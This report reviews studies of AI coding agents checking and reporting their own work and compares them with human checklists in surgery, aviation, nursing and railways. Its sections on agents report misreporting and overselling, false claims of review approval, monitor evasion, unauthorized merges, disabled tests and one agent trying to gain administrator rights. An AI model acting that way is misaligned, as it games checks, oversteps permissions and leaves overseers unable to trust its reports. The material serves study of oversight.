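In one task, GLM-5.2 had to supply a missing mathematical proof in the proof language Coq. It wrote a full proof, which is the marked point, and then compiled it. The compiler rejected one line, which the agent corrected, and the proof then compiled. The first version fails the official tests and the last version passes, so this run counts as a wrong solution, a detected error and a successful repair.

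These replays use the recorded commands only to rebuild a past state. Unlike in replays that estimate a step's effect, the agent does not choose again, so the method shows whether a verdict was accurate but not how the run would have gone without the check.

| Measure | Average of ten models | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Complete solutions that the agent checked | 99.53% | 98.05–100% |
| Wrong solutions in which the check exposed an error | 61.43% | 48.92–71.53% |
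| Exposed errors in solutions that really were wrong | 92.65% | 85.48–98.69% |
| Correct solutions that passed the check | 90.25% | 86.75–93.11% |
| Passed solutions that were correct | 51.52% | 29.75–67.32% |
| Detected errors that the agent repaired by the end | 49.36% | 23.65–75.68% |

The figures for GPT-5.5 show how these rates fit together. Luo and colleagues replayed 262 of its first solutions, and their published rates correspond to roughly these counts:

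| First solution | Error exposed | No error found | No usable result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 66 | 66 | 1 | 133 |
| Correct | 10 | 118 | 1 | 129 |

GPT-5.5 detected 66 of 133 wrong solutions (50%) and repaired about 50 of those 66. Before any check, 129 of the 262 solutions (49%) were correct. Of the 184 that passed its checks, 118 (64%) were correct, so a pass was informative but not very reliable. For the ten models together, the share of correct solutions rose from 32% before checking to 52% among those that passed.

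How often a passed solution is correct depends heavily on what share of solutions were correct before the review. Qwen3.5-9B detected 70% of its wrong solutions, a higher rate than GPT-5.5's, but because only 12% of its first solutions were correct, only 30% of the solutions it passed were correct. An operator can't assume that passes will be as reliable as they were for another model or another set of tasks.

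### What happened after the first solution

Average accuracy rose from 31.9% at the first complete solution to 57.3% at the end of the run, a gain of 25.4 percentage points. Every model improved, by 14.6 to 36.5 points. The steps in between therefore had a substantial effect, even if they missed many errors.

Multiplying the published rates suggests that about 18 or 19 of the 25 points came from runs in which the first round of checks exposed a real error and the agent repaired it. The rest must have come mainly from errors that the first round missed. GPT-5.5 finished 210 of its 267 runs correctly. Its 129 correct first solutions and 50 repairs account for at most 179 of these. Even if all five runs without a replay succeeded, about 26 correct results must have started from wrong solutions whose errors the first checks missed. In these runs, the agent either found the error later or removed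 it while doing further work.

The 51.52% therefore applies only to first solutions after a first round of checks. For GPT-5.5, 79% of finished jobs were correct.

The 25.4-point gain does not isolate the effect of checking, because it compares two moments in the same run, and an agent that could not check its work might have taken more care over its first solution. When Chen, Peng and colleagues told two models not to write new test files, the success rate fell by only 2 or 3 points, which may have been due to chance. However, those agents could still check their work in other ways.

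The gain also depends on where the three judges placed the first complete solution. If they marked it too early, an unfinished solution would count as wrong and finishing it would count as a repair. All three agreed on the exact place in 74% of trajectories, and a majority vote settled most of the others. On 20 trajectories that people had labeled, individual judges got 77% to 87% of the broader labels right.

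Across the ten models, repair rates and final accuracy had a correlation of 0.98. General ability may explain this, since a model that is good at the tasks will tend to write both better first solutions and better repairs. The correlation therefore doesn't establish that repair is the skill to improve.

### Training on the agent's own mistakes

Luo and colleagues then trained three smaller models to check their own work better. The usual approach is to have a stronger model, the teacher, solve tasks from start to finish and train the smaller model to imitate it. The smaller model is then trained only on checks of the teacher's solutions, which contain different mistakes from its own.

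In the new method, the smaller model writes the first complete solution. The teacher, GLM-5.2, then takes over with a temporary instruction to check the solution, repair any defect and check again. The researchers keep only successful runs and delete the instruction. They train the smaller model only on the teacher's part, with the smaller model's part included as background.

| Success on TerminalBench 2.1 | Before training | Trained on whole teacher runs | Trained on teacher's checks of its own work |
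|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% |

Both kinds of training used the same tasks and the same number of examples. Their results differed even more on SWE-bench Verified, which was not part of the training. Training on whole teacher runs lowered success there by 6 to 26 points, while the new method changed it by between −2 and +4 points.

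Better checking explains only part of the improvement. The average gain after the first solution grew from 19.7 to 27.0 points, compared with 24.0 points after training on whole teacher runs. First solutions also became 5.5 points more accurate, even though the training examples began after that stage. The result is still encouraging for operators who require a review, because the trained models checked and repaired their work more successfully without being told to.

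### Checks that miss the error, and findings that change nothing

Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune looked for the reasons why checks fail. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026), agents wrote programs for finite element analysis, which calculates how a structure bends or vibrates by dividing it into small pieces. The researchers examined 249 runs in which an agent finished and submitted a wrong program. Language models classified the weaknesses in its checks, and one run could have several:

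- In 73.1%, the tests left out cases that the task covered.
- In 70.3%, the agent relied on generic consistency checks, which a wrong program can also satisfy.
- In 28.5%, the tests contained the same error as the program.

The last group is the hardest to spot in a log, because the agent does write tests, run them and pass them, and the log records this accurately. All 249 runs had failed, so these percentages do not show how much each weakness matters. Successful agents may have written equally narrow tests for programs that happened to be correct.

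An agent can also reach the right conclusion and then carry on as before. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models software repairs that were solvable until the researchers broke something in the environment, for example by making the source folder read-only. When only outside help could fix the fault, the agents gathered enough evidence to know this in 98.6% of runs. In 33.5%, they still continued until they had used all 80 permitted steps. By step 5, one agent had seen its edit refused, checked who owned the folder and failed to change the permissions. It then tried to gain administrator rights and disabled the failing test.

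This study compared runs with and without a tool for handing the problem to a person. When the scaffold offered the tool, with instructions on when to use it, the share of runs that used up all their steps fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. The agents already had the evidence, and most acted on it once they had an accepted way to stop, except Qwen3-Coder-30B, which rarely used the tool. The handoff messages nearly always included the obstacle, but 35.7% only partly described what the agent had finished and checked, which the next person would need to know.

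### Reports of checks that never happened

Transluce, a research organization that studies AI systems, searched 8,600 real coding sessions for agents that misrepresent their work (Zhang, 2026, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*). The sessions came from SWE-chat, a public collection that developers had agreed to share, and from Transluce's own use of coding agents. A language model judged each session for "overselling", which means presenting the work as more complete or better checked than the transcript supports, and "monitor evasion", which means weakening a review or monitoring process without permission.

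| Share of sessions with a severe case | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |

A case counted as severe if it was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent or had serious consequences. Some agents falsely claimed that review agents had approved their work. Others merged code without authorization, or reasoned that they should not disable tests and then disabled them anyway. One agent said it had converted a set of integration tests, but it had deleted one that it could not get to work.

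A false claim of approval is worse than a review that has no effect, because the record then shows a favorable review that never happened. If a gate or a person relies on the agent's claim, the work goes through. The approval should instead come from the reviewing agent's output, which the agent being reviewed should not be able to write to.

The rates are low, but 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions is about 86 sessions. The large difference between the two collections could come from the users, the tasks or the models, so neither rate reliably predicts the rate for another company's agents.

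### How often work reports are wrong

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, found a much higher figure in the same public collection. They randomly sampled 500 SWE-chat sessions and took at most one report on an agent's work from each, which gave 435 reports. One researcher compared every report with the commands and results before it, and a second verified the labels. Of these reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence.

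The two studies are consistent. Yang and colleagues counted any such claim, including a wrong number or an overconfident explanation, while the 1.8% covers only severe cases. The 37% may be somewhat low for these reports, because claims that the surviving records could not confirm or refute were not counted as unfaithful.

Yang and colleagues used a separate sample to find out what goes wrong. They began with cases in which a user had challenged a report and the agent had admitted the problem. They then classified 339 claims, some of which belong to more than one category.

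| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | An agent passed 225 tests, sent its changes to the wrong repository and reported "Done" |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | An agent filtered a code checker's output down to a line saying that it had run, and reported "All clean" |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | An agent blamed one audio component for a silent player without isolating it from the others |
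| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | An agent called a new release "deployed and healthy" on the basis of a result for an older version |

In each of these examples, the agent had done some real work or run a real check. Another agent tested whether a plugin would start, using a stand-in for the plugin's host program. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin should start normally. The plugin hung on the user's next attempt. A log of completed checks would correctly include this test, but the test covered much less than the agent claimed. Yang and colleagues suggest that reports state the conditions of each check and what remains unchecked.

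This sample favors errors that people notice, because each case required a user's objection and an agent's admission. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which supplied the original cases, has the same bias. Across 20,574 sessions, it reports 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or pushed back. The agent had misreported its own work in 22.58% of these episodes, and that share grew over time even as the overall rate of episodes fell. These figures exclude false reports that developers believed.

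Agents' admissions of failure seem more trustworthy than their claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents had to build or improve other agents, nine final reports conflicted with the records. The agents claimed completion in all nine, and in four they vouched for code that had never run in its final form. None of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion conflicted with the records.

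Outright deception was rare in simpler tests. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave 14 combinations of model and scaffold small coding jobs, each with a tempting shortcut that only looked like a solution. In 12 runs, most combinations never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut. Codex and Gemini CLI did so twice.

Automatic checking of reports looks feasible. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra their categories and had it compare each claim with the log. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the researchers only asked it to look for unfaithful claims, it found 60%, and 79% of those it flagged were unfaithful. The people who labeled the claims worked from the same logs, so both they and the model would miss an error that left no trace there.

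### Ten claims from one system

*PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (Lei and Lei, 2026) is a much smaller case report from the operators of AITRAP, a platform on which 19 agents solve problems together. The platform's coordinator, azone_god, had announced ten fixes to particular code files. Lei and Lei checked whether each named file contained the protective code described in the announcement, and for four of the ten fixes the code was missing.

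The study concludes that a declared pass needs independent verification, but by its own breakdown, none of the four failures was clearly a missing fix. In two cases, the announcement named the wrong file and the code was in a different one. In the third, the code was in a file with the right name, but outside the folders the researchers had searched. In the fourth, it was in the searched folders, and they could not reconstruct why the check had failed.

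Another of their tests required the file to have changed at or after the time of the announcement, but someone who fixes a file and then announces it would normally leave an earlier timestamp. It is also unclear how far the case concerns AI, because Lei and Lei describe azone_god as a coordination agent but disclose that a human author operates it. If a claim names the file, the version and the exact check, somebody else can repeat that check. The fourth failure shows that a verifier's own record needs the same detail.

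### Successes that broke the rules

Correct final results can hide skipped or broken procedures. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, reexamined successful runs on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service jobs for an airline and a retailer. The benchmark scores the final result. Cao and colleagues also required the agent to meet six conditions:

- It followed the company's policy.
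- It described the policy correctly.
- It did what it said it had done.
- It reported prices, dates and other data accurately.
- It respected the customer's stated wishes.
- It answered the customer's questions.

| Agent | Retail success | Retail success with all six met | Airline success | Airline success with all six met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
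| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes contained at least one violation. Mistral beat Kimi on ordinary retail success but fell behind it once violations were counted.

"Violation" here covers statements as well as actions. In the airline runs, actions against policy made up 24% to 35% of the violations, depending on the model, and false or unsupported statements about policies and data made up 35% to 65%. GPT-5 also tended to tell customers that it would make a change and then never call the tool. Counting only forbidden actions would give fewer corrupted successes, but a company that has to answer for what its agent tells customers might want to count every violation.

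GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the agents being tested. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that it had flagged and confirmed its judgment in about 94% to 95% of them. They did not read the unflagged successes in the same way, so the number of violations it missed is unknown. Some successes were also accidental, because the simulated customer occasionally approved a change and ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could take an action that would have counted against it.

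A required step that prevents violations will look unnecessary if a test of it counts only completed tasks. For example, the policy gate that Yu, Kim and Choi tested on retail tasks greatly reduced the share of changes that broke a rule but did not raise task success. Cao and colleagues did not compare runs with and without any procedure, so their figures show how much can go wrong in tasks counted as successes, but not which steps would reduce it.

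### Human review in deployed systems

Many companies rely on a person to catch what the agent's own checks miss. In a commentary, TinyFish cites a survey of 86 deployed agent systems in which 74% relied on human verification, and adds that none of them compared results with and without human review.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports the survey, which received 306 responses from people who build agents, 86 of them about systems in production or pilot use. Every question was optional, and only 31 respondents reported how they evaluate their system, so the 74% is 23 of those 31 rather than a share of all 86. Respondents could choose several methods, and 52% also used a language model as a judge. The sample leans toward the researchers' professional networks, and the researchers present it as evidence of how practitioners work rather than as a fixed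 estimate of prevalence.

The claim about missing comparisons is stronger than the survey supports. Pan and colleagues' evaluation results include no comparison of outcomes with and without human review, but they don't show that no team made one. They report that 39% of respondents had compared their agent with existing software or human work, but such a comparison tests the whole system and can't isolate what the reviewer adds. Several of the 20 teams they interviewed used A/B tests, which send users to different versions of a system and could in principle include a version without review.

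Two of the interviewed teams already collect part of the evidence that such a comparison would need. In their systems, a language model scores its confidence in each response and sends those with low scores to experts, along with a random sample of the rest. The errors that experts find in the sample give an estimate of how many errors the unreviewed responses contain. To learn what the review contributes, the teams would also have to record how often experts corrected a wrong response and how often they made a right one wrong.

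## Human checklists, double checks and compliance rituals

Hospitals, airlines and railways have long required people to complete checks, and researchers have studied both the results and how people carry out the checks. The best-studied example is the Surgical Safety Checklist, which the World Health Organization introduced in 2008. Its original version has 19 items, which the surgical team goes through aloud before anesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Among other things, the team confirms the patient's identity and the site of the operation, checks that the patient has had any antibiotics needed, and counts the sponges and needles at the end.

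### Three studies of the surgical checklist

The table gives rates without and with the checklist in three large studies. Each study counted complications differently, so only the change within a study is meaningful.

| | Eight hospitals (2009) | Ontario (2014) | Norway (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Before and after, no control group | Before and after, nearly a whole province | Five surgical specialties switched in random order |
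| Operations | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 | 2,212 and 3,083 |
| Deaths | 1.5% → 0.8% | 0.71% → 0.65% | 1.6% → 1.0% (operations with full use only) |
| Complications | 11.0% → 7.0% | 3.86% → 3.82% | 19.9% → 12.4% |

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, studied hospitals in eight cities, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. Deaths and complications both fell after the hospitals adopted the checklist, by more than chance is likely to explain. But every hospital adopted it, so the study had no control group. The staff also knew about the study, and people may work more carefully when they know they are being observed (the Hawthorne effect). The results were similar whether or not a researcher was in the room, which rules out only part of this effect.

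They also recorded six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics within an hour before the first cut. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34.2% to 56.7%. But changes in completion did not always match changes in outcomes. At one hospital, teams completed all six steps for 94.1% of patients before the checklist and 94.2% after, while complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. At another, completion and complications both fell slightly. The team introductions and briefings, which nobody measured, could explain this, as could something unrelated to the checklist.

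Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, examined what happened when the province began requiring hospitals to publish how often they used a checklist. They compared the three months before each of 101 hospitals introduced a checklist with the three months after. The odds of death after adoption were 0.91 times those before, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03. If the checklist had worked as well as in the eight hospitals, the death rate would have dropped from 0.71% to about 0.38%. The interval excludes a drop that large but includes a reduction of up to a fifth, which many hospitals would consider well worth a few minutes per operation.

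*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reports a stepped-wedge trial at two hospitals in Norway. All five specialties began without the checklist and adopted it one after another in random order. For most of the trial, some specialties were using it while others were not, so the researchers could adjust for changes over time that affected all of them.

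Their headline result is a drop in complications from 19.9% to 11.5%, but this excludes 820 of the 3,083 operations after the switch because the team did not complete all three parts of the checklist. This is the same mistake as discarding agent runs that skipped a required step, but here it made little difference. With every operation included, the rate was 12.4%, which implies about 15% among the 820.

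The mix of patients matters more. Orthopedic operations, which have far fewer complications than heart and chest surgery, made up 33% of operations before the switch and 55% of those with full checklist use afterwards. After adjusting for specialty, age, health and other factors, Haugen and colleagues still found that the odds of a complication were 1.95 times as high without the checklist (95% interval 1.59 to 2.40). They published this adjusted figure only for fully completed checklists. Only five specialties were randomized, so an unrelated improvement in one department could also have affected the result. The decrease in deaths was not significant overall (p = 0.15) and came almost entirely from the smaller hospital.

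### Recorded and observed completion

Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in 92% of operations between April and June 2010, and in at least 98% after that. A coordinator at each hospital, often an operating-room nurse, typically decided whether a team had completed it, so the published percentages are weak evidence of what the teams did.

*Implementing a surgical checklist* (Levy, Senter and colleagues, 2012) compared checklist records at a children's hospital in Texas with direct observation. The hospital had recorded 100% completion of the part before the first cut. Observers in the operating rooms found that in most cases the teams had covered only 4 of that part's 13 items.

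*Multifaceted interventions improve adherence to the surgical checklist* (Rogers, Kao and colleagues, 2014) describes a follow-up by the same group, in which use of the checklist improved, though it took years. The hospital held safety workshops, adapted the checklist with the people who would use it, and introduced report cards. The share of operations in which the team correctly completed every item rose from zero to 19% and then 61%. The published summary gives no figures on whether patients did better.

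People can do a check differently even when observers record it as complete. A study in OR Manager, a magazine for people who run operating rooms, looked at 591 operations and distinguished covering a checklist item from covering it purposefully. In operations with a delay, teams covered about as many items as in the others (96.3% against 95.6%) but covered fewer of them purposefully (77.1% against 80.5%). The gap is small, and delays may lead to less purposeful checks rather than result from them, since a team that has just discovered missing equipment might hurry through the list.

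*Practical challenges of introducing WHO surgical checklist* found that some teams in a British pilot project used the list to pass on important information about the patient, while others treated it as a "tick box" exercise. Teams became faster with practice and began to use single-word cues such as "antibiotics". One team knew the list so well that it worked from memory and sometimes left items out.

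A quick check can still stop an operation. In *Prospective Investigation of the Operating Room Time-Out Process*, observers watched 166 of the pauses that surgical teams take before the first cut. Most lasted less than a minute, and in about one in ten at least one person was distracted. Ten of the pauses ended early because someone raised a safety concern. Somebody might have raised the same concern a minute later without the pause, so the ten stops can't be counted as harms prevented.

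### Poor use or weak evidence?

Researchers disagree about why Ontario's results were so much weaker than the earlier ones, and some blame poor use of the checklist. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted the hospitals' near-perfect compliance figures in an editorial published alongside the Ontario study, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. On this view, the study measured the effect of ordering teams to use the checklist, and many may have complied only on paper. Almost all the hospitals ran some educational program, but the province did not require training for whole teams.

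Studies that compare complete with incomplete checklists seem to support this explanation. *Surgical Checklist Implementation Project*, by Mayer, Sevdalis and Rout, found that at five British hospitals the odds of a complication were more than 40% lower when teams completed the whole checklist. Teams did so in only 62% of cases, and full completion made no apparent difference for low-risk patients.

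Such comparisons have the same weakness as logs of agent runs. Urbach and colleagues discuss an extreme example from a Dutch hospital. Compared with the period before the checklist, the odds of death were 0.23 times as high when teams completed all of it, 1.16 times when they completed part, and 1.57 times when they completed none. Teams probably skipped the checklist in emergencies, when patients were already more likely to die, since leaving it blank can hardly make surgery more dangerous than it was before the checklist existed.

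The other explanation is that the earlier studies overstated the benefit. Urbach and colleagues point to the lack of control groups, the Hawthorne effect and journals' tendency to publish successes. Several of the studies with large gains had combined the checklist with extensive team training or with further checklists covering the patient's whole stay. In Ontario, six hospitals had significantly fewer complications after adopting the checklist and three had significantly more. Among 101 hospitals, chance alone would produce two or three of each. If only the six that improved had published their results, the checklist would have appeared to work.

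Many single-hospital studies are also too small to show whether checklists reduce complications. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes a British study of 965 orthopedic patients in which complications fell from 8.5% to 7.6%. With so few patients, a real reduction of that size would usually go undetected.

Ontario's hospitals may also have had less to gain from the checklist. In the eight-hospital study, before the checklist, teams confirmed the patient's identity and the operation site aloud in only 54% of cases and gave antibiotics correctly in 56%. In that study's four high-income hospitals, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a change that could easily be due to chance. About 61% of Ontario's operations were outpatient procedures, compared with 10% in the eight hospitals, and outpatients rarely die. But the share of outpatients cannot be the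 whole explanation, because the death rate among Ontario patients who stayed in the hospital fell only from 1.71% to 1.58% (p = 0.11).

Complications fell in the Norwegian trial, which was a stronger test in a wealthy health system, so it is hard to dismiss the early gains as a product of weak design. The Ontario study is still the better guide to what happens when a government orders thousands of teams to use a checklist and lets hospitals report their own compliance. The two results are compatible, but nobody observed how Ontario's teams used the checklist, so the study cannot determine how much of the difference comes from poor use.

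Defenders of any procedure that fails can also easily say that people didn't use it properly. To make that claim testable, they would have to define proper use before seeing the results, then randomly vary the quality of training between hospitals. Because a health ministry can't directly make teams pay attention to a checklist, it needs to know the checklist's effect across all teams, including those that rush through it.

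### Answers given without looking

Airline pilots work through checklists before takeoff and landing. One pilot usually reads out an item, and another looks at the instrument or control and answers. In *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists* (1990), a report for NASA, Asaf Degani and Earl Wiener found that some pilots answered from memory, or ran several items together and replied to them all at once. A pilot who has seen the right setting hundreds of times may also glance at the control and see that setting even when the actual one is different.

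In August 1988, the crew of Delta Air Lines Flight 1141 went through a checklist before taking off from Dallas–Fort Worth. When the second officer read out "flaps", the first officer gave the standard reply for flaps extended to 15 degrees with the indicator light on. US accident investigators concluded that the crew had not extended the flaps, which a heavy airliner needs to take off at normal speeds. A warning that should have sounded also failed. The plane crashed, and 14 of the 108 people on board died. The voice recording contains the correct call and reply, so anyone who judged the check by its transcript would have passed it.

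Degani and Wiener recommended that pilots reply with the actual setting instead of a word such as "set" or "checked". Delta's first officer did give a setting, but a specific answer exposes a wrong setting only if the person answering reads it from the instrument.

In another NASA report, *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (2010), Key Dismukes and Ben Berman analyzed observations from 60 airline flights. The observers counted 899 departures from procedure, of which 194 involved checklists, or about three per flight. The checklist departures included answering without looking, skipping an item and working from memory. Most had no serious consequence, because the setting was usually right or someone caught the problem later. A pilot can therefore go years without noticing that they are answering from habit and no longer checking. Dismukes and Berman attribute these lapses less to carelessness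 than to interruptions, time pressure and the way a frequently repeated task becomes automatic.

### The second nurse

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them to a patient. In an independent double check, the second nurse works out the right medicine and dose without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a "primed" check, the first nurse shares information that could influence the second, for example by asking, "This is 5 milligrams, right?"

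In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Johanna Westbrook and colleagues (2021) had observers follow 298 nurses at a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. To find errors, a reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose compared the observations with the patients' medical records.

Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. The nurses did a primed check for 3,296 of them (92.5%) and an independent one for 36 (1.0%). The other 231 had an incomplete check or none. Compliance was high, but the double checks had no clear association with fewer errors. The odds of an error were 0.89 times as high with a double check (95% interval 0.65 to 1.21). Relatively few doses went without a complete check, so the interval is wide enough to include a useful benefit. The study also provides almost no evidence about independent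 checks, which are presumably what the policy's supporters have in mind, because it included only 36 of them.

Where policy did not require a second check, nurses chose to do one for 416 of 1,577 doses, and these doses had fewer errors (odds ratio 0.71, 95% interval 0.54 to 0.95). People may check more attentively when they have decided that a check is needed. But more careful nurses may also double-check more often, which would make the check look more effective than it is. If nurses mainly double-checked difficult doses, the true benefit would be larger than it appears.

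Each double check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses. Nurses could have spent that time on other care.

### Pointing and calling

On Japanese railways, drivers point at each signal they approach and call out what it shows, even when alone in the cab. Station staff do the same when checking that a platform is clear. The practice, called *shisa kanko*, can look like pure ceremony to a passenger. In 1994, Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute tested it in a laboratory by having people press buttons under four conditions.

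| Condition | Wrong buttons pressed |
|---|---|
| Neither pointing nor calling | 2.38% |
| Pointing only | 1.50% |
| Calling only | 1.00% |
| Both | 0.38% |

Pointing and calling together reduced errors by 84%. The researchers also tested each part separately, and the results suggest that both contribute. Pointing directs the person's eyes to the right object, and calling makes them put the object's state into words. A pilot can say "fifteen" while looking elsewhere, but it is harder to point at a particular signal without looking at it.

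Some of the benefit may come from slowing down. A comparison group that waited for the same time before each press would have helped to measure this. The experiment was also short and counted button presses, not railway accidents. A driver who has pointed at the same signal every working day for ten years may have learned to do it without paying attention. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a step has no effect because it looks ceremonial.

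### Why organizations keep procedures that do little

A hospital that knows its double checks are mostly primed may still keep them. Sociologists have long argued that organizations have reasons to keep a procedure besides its effect on the work. The classic version of this argument is John Meyer and Brian Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). Laws, professions and public opinion define what a proper organization looks like, and an organization that adopts the expected procedures gains legitimacy, meaning outsiders accept it as soundly run. This helps it attract money, customers and staff, and protects it when something goes wrong.

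When the expected procedures don't suit the work, organizations often decouple the two, according to Meyer and Rowan. The formal procedure stays in place for outsiders to see, while employees do the job however they find practical. The arrangement lasts because managers and inspectors avoid looking too closely and assume everyone is acting in good faith.

Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two kinds of decoupling in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012). In policy–practice decoupling, people do not do what the policy requires, as at the Texas hospital that recorded full completion while its teams covered 4 of 13 items. In means–ends decoupling, people follow the policy, but it has little connection to its purpose. The required double checks in Westbrook and colleagues' study may be an example, though a modest benefit remains possible.

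Bromley and Powell argue that means–ends decoupling is becoming more common because outsiders now monitor organizations more closely. Under close monitoring, an organization can no longer ignore a policy, so it hires staff, collects data and complies, whether or not the policy achieves anything. Stricter enforcement could therefore replace a false record with an accurate record of useless work, and doing that work can cost more than keeping a false record.

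Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1997) explains why inspections may fail to reveal the problem. Auditors can rarely inspect all of an organization's work, so they examine its systems for controlling that work. They check whether a procedure exists, whether someone is responsible for it and whether the records are complete. Organizations respond by producing records that auditors can check. Power calls such audits "rituals of verification" because they reassure outsiders even when they reveal little about the quality of the work. He also describes how employees begin to organize their work around what the audit measures, which is a less obvious harm. Ontario's published percentages are open to both problems, since a hospital could reach 100% without changing anything in the operating room.

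In *Mission Improbable* (1999), Lee Clarke argues that some plans serve mainly to persuade the public that experts have a danger under control. He examined plans for cleaning up huge oil spills, evacuating the area around a nuclear power plant and recovering from nuclear war. He calls them "fantasy documents" because nobody had enough experience of such events to know whether the plans could work. Their writers often reasoned from smaller emergencies, for example by treating a supertanker spill as a larger harbor spill. These cases are extreme, and Clarke's argument applies much less to plans that people regularly use and correct.

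Drew Rae and David Provan's *Safety work versus the safety of work* (2019) defines "safety work" as everything an organization does in the name of safety, including risk assessments, training, audits and meetings. It defines the "safety of work" as how well the organization protects people from harm while they do their jobs. Some safety work changes physical conditions, such as by adding a guard to a machine. Other safety work expresses commitment, satisfies outsiders or maintains administrative systems, and its effect on the danger itself is often uncertain. An organization with few accidents will struggle to find out which of its activities matter, because a year without injuries seems to confirm that they all work, and people usually treat an accident as a reason to add more.

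These theories rest mainly on case studies and interpretation, and they do not measure how many procedures are empty. Knowing why an organization adopted a procedure also does little to show whether it works. A hospital may adopt a checklist to satisfy the government and find that it prevents infections. Effective procedures bring legitimacy too, so the fact that regulators like to see a step does not show that it is useless.

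### What a weak procedure can still do

Defenders of checklists and similar procedures reply that judging each check only by its direct effect is too narrow. One of their arguments is that checks help people coordinate. The surgical checklist requires people who may never have worked together to give their names and discuss what could go wrong. Even if no item reveals an error, a nurse who has already spoken may find it easier to speak up later. Haugen and colleagues report mixed evidence for this from a related study. The checklist did not produce the improvement in safety culture that they expected, but teams reported being better able to handle complex situations.

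A procedure can also make someone responsible. If a named nurse must confirm the sponge count, the hospital knows whom to ask, and the nurse knows that nobody else will do it. Adding a second person does not necessarily strengthen that responsibility. When two nurses must sign for a medicine, each may rely on the other, and both may sign without the medicine being fully checked.

The best-supported reply is that a requirement can change the surrounding work. In the eight-hospital study, three hospitals had to start giving antibiotics in the operating room instead of on the ward, where delays were common. Across all eight, correct use of antibiotics rose from 56% to 83%. Testing the checklist by omitting the spoken question for one day would not reveal this effect, because the antibiotics would still be in the operating room.

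Procedures that begin as formalities can also improve. The Texas teams went from completing no checklists correctly to completing most of them correctly. Patient Safety Solutions, a newsletter, describes a relaunch of the surgical checklist after which staff surveys improved in 9 of 12 areas of safety culture, with early signs of fewer deaths and serious complications. These results are preliminary and, like those of the first checklist study, have no control group. They also came from deliberate and sustained effort, so they don't suggest that an empty procedure will become useful through repetition alone.

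### How far the comparison with agents goes

Agents and people can both leave complete records of steps that changed nothing. The ten models that Luo and colleagues studied checked almost all of their solutions but missed more than a third of the wrong ones. The completeness gate in *Evaluation Theater* passed every answer it examined.

The causes are less alike. Surgeons and pilots get tired and bored, but a model's weights don't change between the first risk label of the day and the thousandth. A long trajectory may still affect the labels, for example if the model continues a pattern of "low" labels in its own history. Rest would not help with this, but shorter histories or a separate call to the model might.

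In an operating room, a junior nurse may be afraid to contradict a senior surgeon. Khullar and colleagues found that models can be lenient too, but toward their own work rather than toward a superior. People may tick a box for a check that never took place because they fear blame. An agent has no job or license to lose, so its false reports need another explanation, such as training that rewarded work for appearing complete.

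Organizational theory applies more directly to the companies that deploy agents. A company may keep a risk label because customers and auditors expect one, and may never check whether a gate uses it. Meyer and Rowan's argument helps explain why companies keep such a step, but not why the model always writes "low".

Remedies that work for people also need to be tested on agents. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, critics that saw the full record did no worse, although the case for independent double checks suggests that a reviewing model should not see the agent's reasoning. The lesson from the flight deck may carry over more easily. If the shop agent has to report the number of open orders, it can still invent a number, just as a pilot can answer from habit. The scaffold can prevent this by running the database query itself and inserting the result, so that the answer does not depend on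 whether the agent checks.

Some defenses of human procedures are weaker for agents. Introductions build familiarity within a surgical team, but a single agent has no colleagues to meet, and it cannot take responsibility as a nurse can. A surgeon also carries habits from one operation to the next, while an agent starts each task with no memory of the last one unless the developer trains the model further or the scaffold saves notes between runs. Without either, repeating empty reviews will not teach the agent to review better. The people who run it can learn from those reviews and improve the instructions, as the Texas hospital did with its checklist.

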